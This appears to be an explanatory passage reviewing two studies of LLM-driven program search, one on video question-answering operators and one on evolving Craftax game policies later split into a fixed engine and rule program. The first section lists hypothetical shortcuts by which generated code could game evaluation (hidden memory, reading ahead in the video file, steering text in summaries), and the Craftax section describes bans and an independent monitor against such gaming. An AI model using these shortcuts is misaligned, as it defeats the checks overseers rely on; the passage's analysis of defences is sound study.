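The interface doesn't give an operator future frames or the question. But an operator is ordinary code, and how much the restrictions guarantee depends on how the system enforces them. Liu and colleagues describe the preliminary check only briefly. If it mainly runs the operator on a few examples and inspects the output, several shortcuts could get through:

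- An operator could keep extra frames in a variable that the memory limit doesn't count.
- It could open the video file and read ahead.
- An operator that writes summaries could insert text that steers the answering model towards a particular option. The text would have the right type and length.

Liu and colleagues report none of these shortcuts, but one in a library operator is a greater risk than one in a single candidate, because any later program can use the operator, even if it doesn't descend from the program that introduced it. A stricter engine could save the permitted memory after each frame, check its size, and pass only that memory and the next frame to a fresh process with no access to files. This would stop the first two shortcuts but not the third, which requires checking the content of the summaries.

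An operator that doesn't game the evaluation can still enter the final program without evidence that it works. In one round, the model introduced a new way to choose which frames to discard and tried nine versions. All nine scored exactly 0.753435, the same as the best program from the round before, yet one of them became part of the final program. The scores may have matched because the validation videos rarely filled the 64 available places, so the operator usually had nothing to discard.

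The search tested 89 programs. Four failed to run, and the best scored 0.791. More complex operators often lost to simple ones. For example, summaries of eight frames each beat every attempt to divide the video where the picture changed. The final program also worked on two benchmarks not used in the search. On one of them, it raised the answering model's score from 75.7 to 81.4, which is evidence that the program doesn't rely on a trick that works only on the validation videos. Liu and colleagues didn't run a search with unrestricted code, so their results don't show how the fixed structure affected performance.

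### Evolving freely first and freezing later

A designer who fixes the engine at the start has to guess which parts of the program matter. Gallego (2026) postponed fixing the engine in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*. Coding agents first evolved a C program with no division between engine and policy, and other agents split it afterwards.

Craftax is a survival game with nine floors, and the player sees only the nearby part of the map. The agents could read the game's source code while writing a program to play it, but the program received only what a player sees. When the agents were given only results from whole games, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of new worlds. With feedback on individual floors, saved positions and smaller goals, the rate rose to 50.49%. Agents then improved a later version of this program for the final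 fight and translated it into C++.

The split produced a fixed machine and a rule program. The machine holds the maps, the memory, and skills such as navigation and crafting. The rule program contains the strategy, and the first rule that matches the situation determines the action. The rule program has 149 rules and 152 helper definitions, so it isn't especially short, but it holds nearly all the code that refers to particular floors.

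To show that the split had changed nothing, Gallego required the new version to play exactly like the old one:

1. Run the original program on a set of worlds and record every action, along with the name of the skill behind it.
2. Run the split version on the same worlds from the beginning.
3. Reject it at the first difference in action or skill, or if a game has a different length.

The game is deterministic once the world's random seed is set, so two programs that always choose the same action pass through the same states. Requiring this match is much stricter than requiring equal scores, which two different strategies could achieve. It also gives the agents no score to inflate, because playing better than the original counts as a failure.

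The split version matched the original in all 15,564,565 decisions across 64 development worlds and 256 worlds that the agents never saw, so it performed equally well in these worlds. Gallego also filled the program's temporary memory with junk values beforehand to expose any code that relied on leftover data. Interpreting the rules took 19.7 microseconds per decision, compared with 9.4 for the original, but compiling them reduced this to 9.5.

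Fifteen million matching decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because decisions in the same world are closely related. If decisions differed in 1.2% of all worlds, a random sample of 256 worlds would still miss every difference about one time in twenty. Code for very rare situations may never have run.

The check also covers only the original rules. Under new rules, the player may reach situations that the old strategy avoided, where nobody has checked the machine's behavior. A faithful copy also keeps the original's faults, so if the free search had found a way to exploit a bug in the game, the split version would have exploited it too. The restriction protects only later searches, so the free search needs its own defences.

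Gallego then ran such later searches. The machine stayed fixed, and the model wrote a generator that turns a list of tasks, such as reaching a floor and then collecting coal, into a new control rule. Automatic checks and a manual review enforced bans on reading world seeds or results and on changing the record of progress. A separate monitor judged success from the game's real state, not from what the program reported. On 48 new task lists, the generated programs succeeded in 71.3% of games, compared with 36.2% for the original rules with only a guard added to protect required supplies.

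Writing a separate generator for each task list did no better than sharing generators. On a subset of twelve lists, the separate generators scored 65.6% and the shared ones 69.5%. But the searches for separate generators used the same narrow interface. Gallego didn't let an agent rewrite the whole program for a new task, so these results don't show how much freezing the machine lowered scores.
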